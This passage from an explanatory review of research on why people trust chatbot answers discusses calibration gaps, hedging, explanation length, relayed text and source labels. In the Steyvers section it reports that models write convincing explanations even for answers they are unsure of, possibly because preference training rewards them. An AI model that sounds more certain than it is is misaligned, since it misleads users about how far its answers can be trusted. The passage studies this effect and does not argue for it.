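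A separate group of 88 people compared the information in the original and rewritten answers and rated its similarity at 87 out of 100 on average. The researchers then showed pairs of answers to 178 people and told them the answers would come from a chatbot. Participants chose which answer used more appropriate language, was more credible, or made for a better experience.

The grammatical differences predicted these choices better than which participant was choosing, how sociable they liked chatbots to be, or which professional wrote the original. So register can affect credibility even when the language variety and most of the content stay the same.

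The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prestige, though, because both versions were in standard English and neither was especially grand. Chaves and colleagues explain their results by fit, meaning that people expect a tourist guide to talk a certain way and notice when a chatbot doesn't. They cite an earlier comparison in which people found a chatbot that spoke Shakespearean English, a prestigious style, more fun, but found one that spoke modern English easier to use.

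The rewriting also changed how sure some answers sounded. One original answer said that a cold morning "can be nice for a good midday view" of the area. The rewritten version, "I believe you might like to enjoy a midday view", adds two hedges. A person who chose the original as more credible could have been responding to its confidence.

### Measuring misplaced confidence

To find out whether people believe answers too much, researchers need to know how often the answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer, the model's own numerical confidence in it, and whether it was right.

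The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now well out of date. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these probabilities, and then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

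The main measure is calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by how confident someone was in them, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × |average confidence − share right|)

Imagine that a reader and a model each put a confidence on the same 40 answers, of which 22 are right.

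| Who is judging | Answers in group | Average confidence | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 20 | 90% | 12 (60%) | 30 points |
| Reader | 20 | 60% | 10 (50%) | 10 points |
| Model | 20 | 80% | 15 (75%) | 5 points |
| Model | 20 | 40% | 7 (35%) | 5 points |

The reader's calibration error is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.20. The model's is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.05, so the calibration gap is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. In this example, the model's confidence is a fairly good guide to which answers are unreliable, but its explanations don't convey that to the reader.

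The actual figures for GPT-3.5 were similar. The model's error was 0.104 and the readers' was 0.264, a gap of 0.160, mostly because readers were too confident. The gap was 0.137 for PaLM 2 and 0.024 for GPT-4o mini.

Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they were reading. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5's own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For GPT-4o mini the figures were 78 and 59 per cent. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than others.

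Style may not explain all of this overconfidence. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made some sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who had used such a model for ordinary trivia would reasonably have expected too much of it here. This doesn't explain the overconfidence in PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about 50 per cent both in the experiment and on the full set of questions. Readers may still have expected any well-known AI to do better.

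### "I am not sure"

In a second experiment with 179 new participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence expressed in a model's answers (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). With GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

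For all three models, readers thought an answer was most likely to be right when it was worded as sure, less likely when worded as somewhat sure, and least likely when worded as not sure. This is the best evidence here that an assistant is more believable when it does not hedge, much as the direct witness was in Erickson and O'Barr's experiment.

The longer explanations often differed in more than the hedge, because the model had to invent a reason for the doubt. One unsure explanation of a physics problem ended by recommending a different answer. The nine-word versions are a cleaner test because only the stated confidence changed.

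Readers also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least, but the extra length didn't help them spot wrong answers. Long explanations also contain more reasons, however, and it makes sense for readers to give those some credit. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have needed to pad some explanations with words that added nothing.

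Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write convincing explanations for low-confidence answers. Preference training may encourage such explanations if raters like long, detailed answers. Alternatively, after giving an answer, a model may continue with whatever text fits it best, which is usually an argument for that answer.

They then looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted only ratings of unsure explanations when the model's confidence was 65 per cent or less, of somewhat sure ones when it was above 65 and up to 75 per cent, and of sure ones when it was higher. Readers' calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150, which shrank the gap between their error and the model's by about 71 per cent, from 0.160 to 0.046. The gap halved for PaLM 2, and for GPT-4o mini the readers ended up better calibrated than the model.

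The researchers simulated this using ratings they already had. Nobody used an assistant that adjusted its wording from one question to the next. The researchers also picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look better than it is. But even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' error was 0.203, still well below 0.264.

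Better calibration didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. Knowing that the model was unsure didn't help them, because most had no better answer of their own, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

### A moderate tone

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found that the most assertive of ten short texts was not the most credible, which suggests that hedges don't always lower trust. They wrote the texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, using the same facts but very different degrees of certainty. The most cautious text used phrases such as "might be considered" and "speculative", while the most assertive used "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact".

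The researchers gave each text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to pass on the important parts. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same request, repeated this for a hundred rounds, and then asked for a version for a human reader. An AI judge rated how assertive the texts were on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, because the model made cautious texts more assertive and assertive texts less so.

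About 200 people then read one cautious and one assertive text, either as written or after the hundred steps, and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Cautious, original | Cautious, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
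| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Credibility, trust and persuasiveness rose by between about half a point and just over a point. Readers also found the confidence of both relayed texts more appropriate. Removing hedges can't explain why the assertive text gained, because it sounded less certain after being relayed. This doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues, since the strongest wording from their model was only that it was sure. People seem to believe a confident tone up to a point, and to become suspicious when a text about sweeteners calls something a mathematical fact.

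Readers found the relayed versions more credible, but were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading them. They were noticeably more willing to share the text, which could spread any errors in it.

The researchers had deliberately pushed most of the originals towards one extreme or the other, and a competent editor would probably have made them more credible too. So the experiment doesn't show that readers find AI prose more credible than normal human prose. It also doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of fluency, because the model could change everything about the wording.

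Ghafouri and Ferrara also warn that relayed text can seem more authoritative while containing less information. The evidence for the loss of information comes from a separate experiment with a news story about library renovations. People who read the original answered 81 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent among those who read the relayed version. Hedges were among the first things to disappear from the story. But readers of the relayed version noticed that something was missing and rated it as less informative.

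### The name on the page and the record behind it

People may trust an assistant's answers because of what they believe about the machine. To test this, researchers have to show the same text under different names. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, run in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. The 606 participants each read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were the openings of Wikipedia articles, and two were articles of similar length written by ChatGPT, in which the researchers had found no major mistakes. Some participants saw all four in ChatGPT's interface, some on what looked like a Wikipedia page, and some as plain text.

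People found the same texts about equally credible whether they appeared in an interface with ChatGPT's name or on a plain page. This is the only experiment here that isolates the effect of the machine's reputation.

That result may not hold now. More than a quarter of the participants had never used a program like ChatGPT or didn't know of one, so the name can't have meant much to them. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them must have formed an opinion of it.

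Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but not more competent or trustworthy. This counts against fluency as a general explanation of why texts seem credible. However, both styles were encyclopedic, and both may already have been clear enough that extra clarity made no difference.

Huschens and colleagues describe research from 1951 by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, who found that people came to believe messages from untrustworthy sources more as they forgot where the messages came from. If the same happens with assistants, a warning that an answer comes from an AI could work at first and then lose its effect.

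None of these experiments varied how often an assistant had been right before. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because past accuracy is probably the most common reason people would give for trusting an assistant. People also argued about whether to trust Wikipedia in its early years. In 2005 an article in *Nature* found it not significantly less accurate than *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which gave people a reason to trust it besides its style.

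An experiment could have two groups use assistants that sound exactly the same for a few weeks, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. If both groups then trusted the next answer equally, their trust would come mostly from the assistant's style or reputation. If the group with the more accurate assistant trusted it more, much of the trust that seems to come from style might come from experience with the assistant.

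Experience with one assistant may be a poor guide to another. Someone used to a cautious model that admits when it doesn't know something might reasonably take any direct answer as a sign of knowledge, which would be a mistake with a model that often guesses. A guess that begins "I'm not certain, but" does far less harm than one given in the same tone as the model's other answers.

### When sounding like AI counts against a text

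People could also trust text less when they recognise its style as AI. Juzek and Ward's experiments offer some evidence of this, since participants tended to avoid abstracts that opened with "delve" or contained "nuanced". But participants chose the abstract they preferred, so the experiments didn't directly measure whether they believed it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found a stronger reaction to personal writing. People read social media posts about changing jobs, either in their original form or after a hundred successive passes through Gemini. Readers rated the originals 5.25 and 6.02 out of 7 for how genuine they felt, and the Gemini versions 3.72 and 4.74. Readers of the Gemini versions also felt less connected to the author. Gemini had removed much of the emotion, so readers could have been reacting to duller posts rather than recognising AI writing.

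The same style can evidently be welcome in one setting and unwelcome in another. Some of Basoah's participants liked the standard agent because it sounded like the AI they expected, whereas the readers of the posts expected a person. Even so, people can find a message fake without thinking it false. Someone who gets a stiff, machine-written party invitation may be a little hurt but will still believe the date it gives. Marcus Olang's client likewise objected to how the proposal sounded, not to its claims.
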